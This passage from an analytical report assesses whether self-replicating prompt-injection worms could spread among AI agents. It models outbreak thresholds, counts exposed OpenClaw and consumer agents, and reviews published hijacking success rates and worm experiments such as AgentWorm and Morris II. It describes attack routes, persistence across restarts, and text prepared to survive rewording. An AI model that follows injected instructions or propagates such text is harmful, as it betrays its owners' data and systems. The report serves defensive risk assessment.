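*AgentWorm*'s conclusion that frequent cleaning cannot prevent a mass outbreak by itself is too strong. By the threshold formula, with five contacts per cycle, cleaning 67% of infected agents per cycle would stop the outbreak at the lowest success rate, and cleaning 81% would stop it at the highest. Whether owners could manage that depends mostly on how long a cycle is.

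The result for k = 1 also depends on when cleaning can reach newly infected agents. In the model, cleaning can catch agents infected during the same cycle, so when g is 0.5, ks must exceed 1 for the infection to grow, and here it is 0.63. If cleaning reached only agents infected in earlier cycles, ks would need to exceed g, and the same outbreak would grow by 13% per cycle.

The charts in *AgentWorm* label ks as the reproduction number, which gives values from 2.0 to 4.2. These are infections per cycle. Over the lifetime of an infection with g = 0.05, the paper's own rates give 21 to 32. (The formula at the start of this section gives higher values, because it makes new victims wait until the next cycle before they infect anyone.)

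### How much the projection depends on its assumptions

The figure of five contacts is an assumption. Some real data come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that agents replied to an average of 11.7 others in the site's first three and a half days. At that pace, five contacts would take about a day and a half. But the median agent replied to only one other, so the average does not describe a typical agent. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found an average of 4.2 connections per agent in its sample, but this is a total, not a rate per cycle.

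Replies are an imperfect measure of contact, because an agent can read a malicious post without answering it. Replies matter more for *AgentWorm*, whose success rates come from conversations of up to eight turns, with up to three attempts on each target. On Moltbook, 93.5% of comments received no reply, so an infected agent there would seldom get the chance to keep trying to persuade its target.

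The length of a cycle in real time is also undefined. At the highest success rate, the projected outbreak nears its final level in seven or eight cycles. That would be about as fast as Slammer if a cycle lasted a minute, Code Red if it lasted an hour, and Conficker if it lasted a week.

The threshold also depends on the length of a cycle, because owners clean infected agents at the same rate however often agents contact each other. Suppose owners clean 5% of infected agents per day. To spread, an attack needs a success rate of just over 1% if agents make five contacts a day, about 0.04% if they make five an hour, and almost 9% if they make five a week.

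The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to give in at every contact. A success rate of 0.40 could instead mean that 40% of agents always give in and the rest never do. The outbreak would start equally fast in both cases, but it would level off at 95% of all agents in the first and 38% in the second. The trials suggest that agents' actual behavior falls between these two cases. Against the language model GLM-5, the attack succeeded on the first attempt in 48% of cases and within three attempts in 56%. If the attempts had been independent, 86% would have succeeded within three, so an agent that resisted once was probably more likely to resist again.

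*AgentWorm* acknowledges that real spread would be slower than in its tests, because other messages would compete for an agent's attention and people might notice and intervene. Even if these effects were large, an outbreak could still grow, because most of the paper's cases are far above the threshold. But they could easily change the outbreak's speed and final size.

### When cleaned agents stay clean

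If cleaning an agent only means resetting it, it is reasonable to assume that the agent can be reinfected immediately. Wu and colleagues also assume that recovery gives no lasting immunity. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants infecting one another through documents their users shared. It points out that a document still in circulation can infect an assistant again after a reset.

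A fix that made each cleaned agent permanently immune would change the outcome. In the standard equations for this case, with the same contacts and success rates, cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle would limit the peak to 8 to 22% of agents infected. The outbreak would then die out, but 63 to 88% of agents would have been infected at some point. If only 5% of infected agents were cleaned per cycle, more than 80% of all agents would be infected at the peak and nearly all would be infected eventually.

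A fix does more good if it reaches agents before the infection does. Making a share f of the pool immune in advance multiplies the reproduction number R by 1 − f, so stopping the outbreak requires f to be at least 1 − 1/R. For the *AgentWorm* cases, that threshold is 95 to 97% of agents when g is 0.05, and 37 to 58% when g is 0.5. The outbreaks level off at these same percentages because, in the model, the worm cannot infect an agent that is already infected or immune.

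### When a few agents have most of the contacts

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured reproduction numbers in 12 simulated outbreaks among 30 assistants each. On average, early victims infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model, and later victims infected fewer than one. Some decline is unavoidable in a small group. Every victim after the initial ones has exactly one source, so the average over a finished outbreak must be below one.

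The infection spread very unevenly. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of the transmissions. A single document could also cause much of the spread. In one run, one file accounted for 22 of 30 infections, directly or through the assistants it infected. Total infections grew in roughly a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, because the attack could spread only when users exchanged documents. The steps are units of the simulation's schedule, so this rate can't be converted to hours.

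Real contacts among agents are uneven too. *MoltGraph* (2026) followed 11,874 agents on Moltbook for 30 days and found that the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement. If contacts were equally concentrated and the average were still five, each agent in the top 1% (a hub) would have 145 contacts and each of the others would have 3.6. Since 29% of contacts would lead to a hub, the average newly infected agent would have about 45 contacts. With 5% cleaned per cycle, the success rate needed for growth would fall from about 1% to 0.12%. This assumes that hubs read as much as they write, which may not be true of agents that mostly broadcast.

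Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied the same kind of reinfection model on networks where a few members have enormous numbers of connections. In sufficiently large networks of this type the threshold disappeared, so an infection could persist however weakly it spread, but weak infections stayed rare. At one spreading rate too low for an infection to survive in a uniform network, their approximate formula gives about 7% of members infected. Halving that rate reduces the share to about 0.25%. This pattern of persistent but rare infection matched their data on computer viruses from 1996 to 2000, which survived for months after antivirus software could detect them but affected only a tiny fraction of computers.

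Defenders can also focus their effort on hubs. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey of network research, cites a model in which immunising 20% of the hubs in a growing network prevented infection. In the Moltbook-based example, securing the top 1% of agents would leave the others with about 2.5 contacts each and raise the success rate needed for growth from 0.12% to about 2%. This would stop a weak attack, but the laboratory success rates in *AgentWorm* are at least 20 times the 2% threshold.

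## How many agents could be hijacked, and how easily?

*AgentWorm* used 40,000 agents in its projection because roughly that many OpenClaw agents were in use. The number of susceptible agents is smaller because no attack works on every agent. Estimating that number requires knowing how many agents there are, how often hijacking attempts succeed, and roughly how similar the agents are. An attack that works on one agent matters far more if the same text works on most of the others.

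### Counting the agents

Self-hosted agents, which owners install on machines they control, are the easiest to count. The figure of 40,000 comes from OpenClaw's telemetry (usage data sent back to the project) for April 2026. Researchers outside the project have instead scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control panel. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that the program by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. A scan therefore finds only the agents whose owners opened the panel to the internet.

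Counts from the scans vary widely. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* cites a count of 28,663 internet addresses by SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other companies' security. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the company's count had passed 135,000 by 12 February. Penligent, a security vendor, collected several rival counts, including a press report that SecurityScorecard's live dashboard had later passed 220,000. By the end of March, the number had fallen to 63,070 machines, all of which answered a probe on the day of the count, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

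| Date in 2026 | Count | Counted by | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control panels open to the internet |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Bitsight | Agents open to the internet |
| By 12 February | 28,663 | SecurityScorecard | Addresses with an open control panel |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Agents open to the internet |
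| After 12 February | Over 220,000 | SecurityScorecard's dashboard | Agents open to the internet |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys | Machines that answered that day |
| April | Over 40,000 | OpenClaw project | Active agents, open or not |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The project counted fewer active agents in April than Censys found open to the internet at the end of March, but the total number installed should be larger, since it includes every agent a scan finds. Perhaps many owners had stopped using OpenClaw but left it installed, or had turned the telemetry off. Either way, 40,000 is probably too low for installations, though it may be about right for agents in regular use. A reasonable range for spring 2026 is 40,000 to a few hundred thousand, and these figures are now more than half a year old.

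An agent with a locked control panel is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it still reads its owner's email and an attacker can hijack it by sending a message. Open panels pose a more conventional danger. According to Techzine, 12,812 of the 28,663 addresses in the early scan, or 45%, ran versions with flaws that would let an attacker take complete control of the machine. An ordinary worm could exploit such flaws without involving the language model.

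Consumer agents are far more numerous. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent, within a month and a half, according to CNA. On 2 December, OpenAI made its equivalent, Dots, available to subscribers paying $20 a month. Some people sign up and never connect their email or anything else worth hijacking, so there are fewer agents than accounts. But if only one Muse account in ten were in regular use, there would be a million such agents, 25 times the telemetry count for OpenClaw.

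Coding agents and browser agents are harder to count. They don't listen for connections from the internet, so scans miss them. They are also often a feature of a larger product, and the number of people who have the product is a poor guide to how many let the agent act for them. The rest of the estimate therefore relies on OpenClaw for the self-hosted agents and Muse for the consumer ones, and the total for all kinds is certainly higher.

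### What agents may do without asking

A hijacked agent is much less useful to an attacker if it has to ask its owner before every action. In OpenClaw's default configuration, *AgentWorm* explains, the language model alone decides whether to run a command, change a file, fetch a web page or send a message. The program connects to more than 50 messaging platforms. Owners can restrict commands to an approved list or limit which files the agent can touch, but they have to set this up themselves, and many give the agent standing instructions to act without waiting for permission.

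Coding agents used to ask for permission more often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode that replaces most of these requests with an automatic safety check, and Anthropic made it the default in mid-August 2026. Anthropic describes two layers of protection in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results it published with the model. One looks for injected instructions in whatever the agent is about to read, and the other blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The same protection is available when Claude controls a browser.

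Consumer agents have the broadest permissions over their owners' personal affairs. According to *Fortune*, Dots can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through the accounts their users have connected. These capabilities are enough for a prompt worm to spread.

The trend makes sense because people who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day stop reading what they approve. An automatic check may well catch more attacks than a tired human would. But the trend also means that the speed of an outbreak would depend less and less on when owners look at their screens, and that an attack's success rate depends on how well the model and its filters resist it.

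### How often one attempt succeeds

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish success rates for attempted hijackings, but they use different tests. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, generates attacks in simulated environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from August 2026. Attacks typed directly to GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in material the agent reads, such as emails, web pages and files, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the two other models in the family, Terra and Luna.

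In October, Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the next-generation model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If the two tests are comparable, OpenAI cut the success rate of direct attacks by about four fifths, but that of indirect attacks, which matters for hijacking, by only about a quarter. The smaller improvement against indirect attacks fits the explanation in the first section, since a model can learn to rank its developer above its user more easily than it can tell an email's content from an instruction.

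Anthropic's headline figure comes from a benchmark built by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. It chose 1,804 attacks from these competitions that had worked on several models, and now tries them on new models in 37 scenarios. Each attack is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, 0.4% against Claude Opus 5 and 0.6% against Fable 5.

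Anthropic also reports how often an attacker would find at least one working attack in 15 tries. The figure was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the best result for another company's model), and between 24% and 53% for most of the other models. If every try had the same chance of success, 9.2% within 15 tries would mean about 0.6% per try, 24% would mean about 1.8%, and 53% would mean about 4.9%. These per-try rates are minimums, because the average would be higher if some attacks were better than others.

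The comparison favours Anthropic somewhat less than it appears to. Gray Swan tested the rival models through their public services, which may include extra filters, and tested the Claude models without their prompt-injection filters, which would tend to make Claude look worse. But Anthropic chose which tests to put in its own system card. It left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attacks written for a particular model do better against it. This is fair, but it means that none of the reported rates is for a model whose weaknesses the attackers had studied.

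In the last section's example of five contacts per cycle, with owners cleaning 5% of infected agents, an outbreak needed a success rate of about 1% to grow. GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is above that and Fable 5.1's 0.1% is well below it. Neither number measures a worm's success rate, though. The tests count an attack as successful if the agent takes one harmful action, whereas a worm also has to get the agent to pass on a working copy of the text. The tests also average over many attacks, and someone releasing a worm would use their best one.

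### When the attacker can adapt

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks measures how well it resists what people have already tried, but real attackers can adapt to a defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), using attacks tuned to each defense. Previously reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defenses. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

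CAISI had found much the same thing with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing test suite hijacked it 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack testers developed for it succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, because a language model can respond differently to the same text.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for that product that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of attempts. The sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even a few successes would be very unlikely if the attack's true success rate were close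 to zero. Both results can be correct, because the firm measured resistance to its 72 scenarios and Rehberger's attack was not among them.

Anthropic agrees that fixed tests can give false comfort, and its system card includes adaptive ones. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from earlier attempts and gets 200 tries at each scenario. The card's results for Fable 5.1 range from well under 1% to more than half:

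| Setting | Attacks | Success per attempt without injection filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (Gray Swan benchmark) | Fixed set from competitions | 0.1% | Not given |
| Computer use | Adaptive | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | Fixed set, built against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding | Adaptive | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

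The Opus 5 results best show how much the attacker matters. Gray Swan ran both versions of Shade against the same model on the same 40 coding scenarios. The first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, and the second, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. The ranking of models also depends on the test. Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack in both coding tests when the filters were off.

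Most of Fable 5.1's weakness to hijacking in coding comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Fable 5.1's safety classifiers flag as possibly dangerous cybersecurity work. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifiers sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded on none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself and, based on these figures, on nearly nine in ten of those that Opus 4.8 handled. This isn't a clean comparison of the two models, because the classifiers may have sent the most aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8. The distinction hardly matters to the agent's owner, since a successful hijacking puts their files at risk whichever model answered.

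Anthropic calls the stronger test deliberately permissive because Shade was tested on the same scenarios used to prepare it. A real attacker, it points out, usually doesn't know how the victim has set up an agent and risks detection with every failed attempt. This reasoning fits an attack on one company better than it fits a worm. A worm's author could prepare undetected for as long as necessary on copies of a popular agent, but the worm would then have to hijack each victim within a few attempts. So the most relevant success rate is that of a well-prepared attack on a victim it has not been tried on before.

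The browser test comes closest to that. Its attacks worked against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on newer models, ten times in each of 110 scenarios. They succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 6.04% on Fable 5. With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the true rate for these attacks would probably be below 0.3%. Given Rehberger's result, that estimate may not hold for attacks designed with auto mode in mind.

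Repeated attempts also show whether some agents are more resistant than others or whether results vary only from one attempt to the next. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would reach 78.6% after only eight attempts. The percentages after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test. Apparently the attacker succeeded easily in some scenarios and never in three of them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. An outbreak among agents like these would end before infecting every agent, as in the last section's example where some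 agents can't be hijacked.

By September, attackers could hijack Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 2,800 attempts across 14 computer-use scenarios. Even allowing for differences between the tests, that is a very large improvement in seven months, but the improvement is uneven across the industry. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, built by the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. One of these is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor believes has not been hijacked in any other benchmark. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has an interest in such findings, but they agree with the competitions, in which every model eventually failed.

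### How often agents meet hostile text

A worm brings its own hostile text to each victim. In the equivalent of a drive-by download, the attacker has to place the text where agents will read it, so it matters how much of this text already exists and how often agents come across it.

Google and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, have found injected instructions on public web pages. It is hard to estimate the risk to agents from the number of such pages, because agents don't visit pages at random. *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos et al., 2008) addressed the same problem for drive-by downloads by measuring the share of Google searches that returned at least one malicious page, which was about 1.3%. The comparable number for agents would be the share of tasks in which an agent reads at least one page with instructions meant to hijack it.

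Moltbook offers a more direct measurement because it is a social network intended for agents to read. In early 2026, Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found prompt injections in 506 of the posts it sampled, or 2.6%. At that rate, an agent that read 100 posts would have a 93% chance of encountering at least one injection.

Agents do not follow every injection they read. An agent that read 1,000 posts on Moltbook would encounter about 26 injections. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, the agent would have a 2.6% chance of being hijacked at least once. If each had a 2.87% chance, that figure would rise to 53%. These estimates almost certainly overstate the danger from the posts that Simula found, because the success rates come from attacks that professional testers or competitors had refined, while anyone can post on Moltbook. Some of the injections may also have been experiments or jokes.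 Still, the estimates suggest that agents on such a network encounter injections so often that whether they are hijacked depends almost entirely on how well their models resist.

Email could produce equally high exposure without agents having to visit anything. Anthropic points out that an attacker need not choose a target, since one message sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. If 10 million agents each received one message, a success rate of 0.1% would hijack 10,000 of them. A rate of 2.87% would hijack 287,000, nearly as many victims as Code Red, without any agent infecting another. A large enough number of agents can therefore make up for a low success rate, although email providers would probably block most of a mailing that large, as they do with ordinary spam.

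### Are the agents alike enough?

The calculation for email treats each agent's chance of being hijacked as independent, but agents that use the same model and software will tend to resist or fall for the same attacks. This makes the outcome of any one attack less predictable. Most attacks would hijack almost no agents, but an occasional one might hijack a large share of the agents with the same setup.

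Past worms needed their victims to have something in common, and most agents run on a model from one of a few companies. The attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark had already worked on several models, so at least some attacks don't depend on the details of a single model. Attacks also survive upgrades to some extent, as the browser test shows. Anthropic replaces its models quickly. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 only about two months after the system card. A new model can stop many old attacks at once for everyone who uses it, but probably not all of them.

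Self-hosted agents also have settings in common. In April 2026, *AgentWorm* collected every OpenClaw configuration file that GitHub, the code-sharing site, had publicly indexed. Of the 104 files, 49 were templates for others to copy, 36 were backups of configurations people had used, 14 belonged to active deployments and 5 were in some other format. Removing duplicates and files that could not be read automatically left 82. None had turned on the sandbox, the only built-in protection that stopped the worm in *AgentWorm*'s trials, and only 3 restricted which commands the agent could run.

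Many of these owners had thought about security. In 29 of the 36 backups, the agent's control panel required a login. A login keeps strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but it has no effect on messages that arrive through a channel the owner has approved, or on text the agent fetches by itself.

The survey also covered 393 templates for the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and rules, taken from the two largest community collections. More than half (216) contained no security instructions. The others mostly had rules about privacy, such as never recording passwords. Almost none included an instruction to protect the agent's own configuration from changes that other agents suggest. *AgentWorm* gives the number as zero in one place and as fewer than five in another. Because owners copy these templates, a weakness in a popular one can spread to thousands of agents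 before any attacker is involved.

Inconvenience explains part of this. The survey found 14 complaints on GitHub about failures in OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before choosing a weaker setting. Mirai's victims had a similar reason to keep their factory passwords, which caused them no trouble until someone else used them.

It is unclear how well the survey represents OpenClaw owners in general. If the 82 files were a random sample, finding no sandboxes would mean that at most about 4% of owners used one. For the 14 active deployments alone, the limit would be about 23%. But people who publish their configuration on GitHub are not a random sample. Careful owners may be less likely to publish such a file, and companies that run OpenClaw for their staff would normally keep theirs private. The survey is good evidence that running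 OpenClaw without a sandbox is common, but it can't show that sandboxes are as rare among all owners as they are in these files.

Agents vary more in other respects. Owners of OpenClaw agents choose their own language model, and this choice has a large effect on how easily an agent can be hijacked. *AgentWorm*'s success rates of 0.40 to 0.84 come mainly from models by the Chinese developers MiniMax, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, and the rates may be much lower for agents that run on the best-defended models. Agents also have different memories, tasks and standing instructions, which the model reads along with the attack. Messaging platforms limit the length and format of messages, and some moderate them, so text that passes intact through one platform may arrive incomplete through another.

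Differences between agent programs are also a barrier, though not a very high one. *AgentWorm* tested its attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with a similar design. The original version failed because Hermes loads its files differently and scans new extensions for suspicious commands. A version adapted to Hermes succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent attack on OpenClaw with the same language model. Both programs have the underlying weakness, but the attack has to be adapted to each, so an outbreak that started among OpenClaw agents would probably stay there unless its author had also prepared for other programs.

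Mirai is the closest parallel among earlier outbreaks because its victims came from many manufacturers and shared only one weakness, their factory passwords. Agents also share a weakness, since they all read instructions and data as a single text. But a factory password works every time, whereas an injection that works on a model today may fail on it tomorrow because the owner's inbox has changed. Agents are therefore less uniform than the small number of models would suggest, and an attacker can't predict what will happen on the next victim as reliably as Mirai's creators could.

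### The pool compared with Code Red's and Mirai's

Code Red infected about 359,000 computers and Mirai about 600,000 devices at its peak. OpenClaw has 40,000 active agents, too few for an outbreak of that size even if all of them were susceptible. At the success rates in *AgentWorm*, one determined attempt on each agent would hijack between 16,000 and 34,000 of them. That is more than the Witty worm infected and less than half of Slammer's total. Combining the highest scan count, 220,000, with the highest success rate gives 185,000 hijacked agents, about half the number of computers Code Red infected. This is close to a worst case for spring 2026, because it assumes that all those agents were still running and used the most easily hijacked model in the trials.

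The consumer agent Muse has about ten million accounts in the US and Canada alone. About the same number of machines ran the web server software that Code Red attacked, and the worm infected 3.6% of them. An attack on an agent with ten million users would have to hijack the agents of 3.6% of those users to match Code Red, and 6% to match Mirai. Published success rates for single attempts on leading models range from 0.1% or less to nearly 5% in ordinary tests and are far higher in adaptive ones, so some fall below these thresholds and others above. There are therefore probably already enough vulnerable consumer agents for a mass outbreak, at least if the attack is well prepared.

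But a consumer agent runs on its maker's own computers, so the maker can change the model, the filters and the permissions for all ten million users at once, much as MySpace could take its whole site offline to remove Samy. The web servers that Code Red infected belonged to many thousands of separate owners, and so do OpenClaw agents. An attacker who wants agents that nobody is watching would find them among the self-hosted ones, but there may not yet be enough of those.

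## What have experiments with self-spreading prompts shown?

A prompt worm keeps spreading only if the copy each agent passes on still works. In some published experiments, the software around the model stores and forwards the text exactly. In others, the model has to reproduce the text and may shorten or reword it. This difference explains much of why some attacks traveled further than others.

### The experiments of 2024

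Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), attacked email assistants that keep incoming mail in a searchable archive. To draft a new message, the assistant gives the model the most relevant emails from this archive. If a malicious email is among them, the model copies the attacker's text into the draft, along with private details from the other emails. The recipient's assistant then archives the message, and the cycle can start again.

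Cohen and colleagues wrote an assistant and tested it on a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, to avoid releasing a worm into real mailboxes. About one in five of the emails it generated compromised another assistant. At that rate, the reproduction number would exceed one if an infected assistant wrote more than five emails before its owner cleaned it, which could easily happen within a day. But this assumes that every recipient uses a similar assistant and that the archive search keeps retrieving the malicious email.

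*Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, applied the idea to agents that cooperate on a task and send each other messages directly. The malicious text copied itself from one agent to the next through these messages. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, the attack did not persist between sessions.

Agent Smith, also from 2024, simulated up to a million agents that could process images. The attack placed a doctored image in one agent's memory, and the image spread as agents interacted in pairs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that the infection grew exponentially at first. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) repeated the attack on small image-and-text models. With one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a measure of harm that stays at zero in an uninfected population rose from 0.05 in round 4 to 0.84 in round 32.

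The repeat run supports the original finding, but neither simulation tests whether a model would choose to pass anything on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that when a system stores incoming text and images verbatim, "the architecture does the copying". Simulating a million agents shows how fast an infection could grow under those conditions, but not how often real agents would encounter them.

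### AgentWorm's infection trials

In March 2026, researchers from Peking University and four other universities released *AgentWorm*, originally called ClawWorm. They tested it on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw. The worm reached its targets through a web page that an infected agent recommended, an extension from OpenClaw's community marketplace, or a direct message containing the attacker's text.

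The researchers combined each route with three harmful tasks: collecting information about the host computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five language models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the attacker's instruction, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then repeated the attacker's text in reply to an ordinary message. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded.

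| Model | Web page | Marketplace extension | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

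GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most attacks through web pages and direct messages but accepted about nine in ten malicious marketplace extensions. Extensions normally come with instructions, so an agent is less likely to treat those instructions as suspicious. The researchers had put the malicious extensions in place beforehand, so the 82% figure doesn't account for the chance that the real marketplace's malware scan would have caught one.

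The average success rate was 69% when the harmful task was collecting information, 62% when it was wasting resources and 57% when it was fetching further orders. The detailed results don't support *AgentWorm*'s conclusion that success depends entirely on the route and not on the task. Direct-message attacks on GLM-5 succeeded 62% of the time when the task was to collect information but only 16% when it was to fetch further orders. The task made little difference for MiniMax-M2.5, because nearly all direct-message attacks on it succeeded.

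The 63% probably understates how readily the text could spread, because an agent that failed to carry out the harmful task could still repeat the text to others. Kimi-K2.5 completed all three stages in 40% of trials but repeated the text in 55%. Across the five models, agents repeated it in about 73% of trials. The projection for 40,000 agents was based on the lower figures, which count only trials where the agent also carried out the harmful task.

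In a separate set of 90 trials, the stored instruction remained after five restarts in every trial. The harmful task ran again after 78 to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. No agent removed the instruction without outside help.

### Why rewritten text faded

A successful trial showed that an agent would repeat the text, but not that the repeated text would hijack another agent. To test that, the researchers ran 90 chains, 30 for each route, in which each infected agent had to infect the next. They stopped every chain at five hops, so the results can't show how far the longest chains would have gone.

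| Route | Average chain length | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace extension | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

The marketplace chains averaged 4.8 hops, so most of them must have reached the limit. Direct-message chains broke early more often. In those chains, the model has to write the whole text out again at each hop, and each version sounded less authoritative and made a vaguer request. With a web page or an extension, the infected agent only has to pass on a pointer, so the next agent reads the same file as the one before.

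A steady success rate of 74% per hop would not stop an outbreak, because an infected agent that contacted five others would still infect almost four of them. But the rate keeps falling, so an outbreak that began strongly could die out after several generations. Five hops are too few to tell whether the text would eventually become harmless or settle into a shorter form that still worked.

The chains also seem to have run only on MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the easiest of the five to hijack. A more resistant model would break chains sooner. It might also reword the text differently, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would help or hurt the worm.

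When a worm spreads through a shared file, every infection depends on the same page or extension. If the host removes it, agents that are already infected have nothing to pass on. A worm that travels as text doesn't have this weakness, but that kind of worm faded.

### From one agent program to another

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, published by Zha and Wang in May 2026, tested whether a worm could cross between different agent programs. They chose three open-source programs and withheld their names while the developers worked on fixes. An automated search of the source code found 31 places where an agent could store text that the program would later show to the model.

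A single message from an ordinary account started a three-hop chain in each program. A fourth three-hop chain crossed from one program to another with the attack unchanged. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, because the agents ran on a schedule, read what they had stored and sent it on.

This appears to conflict with *AgentWorm*, whose attack had to be adapted before it worked on a second program, Hermes Agent. The programs may have differed more in that case. The 57% success rate on Hermes also came from only 60 trials, all using a marketplace extension and MiniMax-M2.5, so it is weak evidence about other models or routes.

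Zha and Wang also tried to overcome fading by preparing text that would keep its effect when a model summarised or reworded it. They report that it worked better than unprepared text, but give no figures. Fading therefore can't be relied on to stop a prompt from spreading, though it's unclear how much an attacker could reduce it.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* provides less evidence than *AgentWorm*. It reports 100% success rates for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but doesn't state the number of trials. Both were small models that newer ones had long since replaced. It describes other results only as "high" or "lower". The paper also warns that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if agents woke up often enough, but the table meant to show the time taken contains no times.

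Zha and Wang infer from the two models that the weakness lies in how agents are built rather than in any particular model. The design makes the attack possible, but *AgentWorm*'s results on a single program show that the choice of model also matters a great deal.

### Assistants that share only documents

The agents in those experiments could send each other messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, the assistants were connected only through documents. Each assistant ran on OpenClaw and acted only when its owner asked it to read, write or edit something.

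The researchers planted the attack in one document and followed it through 36 simulated settings, such as a hospital office or a group planning a party, each with 3 to 12 people. An assistant counted as infected if its memory contained the attacker's goal, which ranged from a preference for a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. Larger runs had 30 people, three infected documents and up to 60 time steps.

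| Model | Assistants infected, small settings | Small runs reaching four hops | Assistants infected, 30-person runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

Luna's result is especially useful because Luna belongs to a recent family of OpenAI models, and *AgentWorm* tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An assistant running on Luna adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time when it read an infected document. The goal spread more slowly than that rate suggests because copying was again the weak step, and infected assistants often left the goal out of the documents they wrote.

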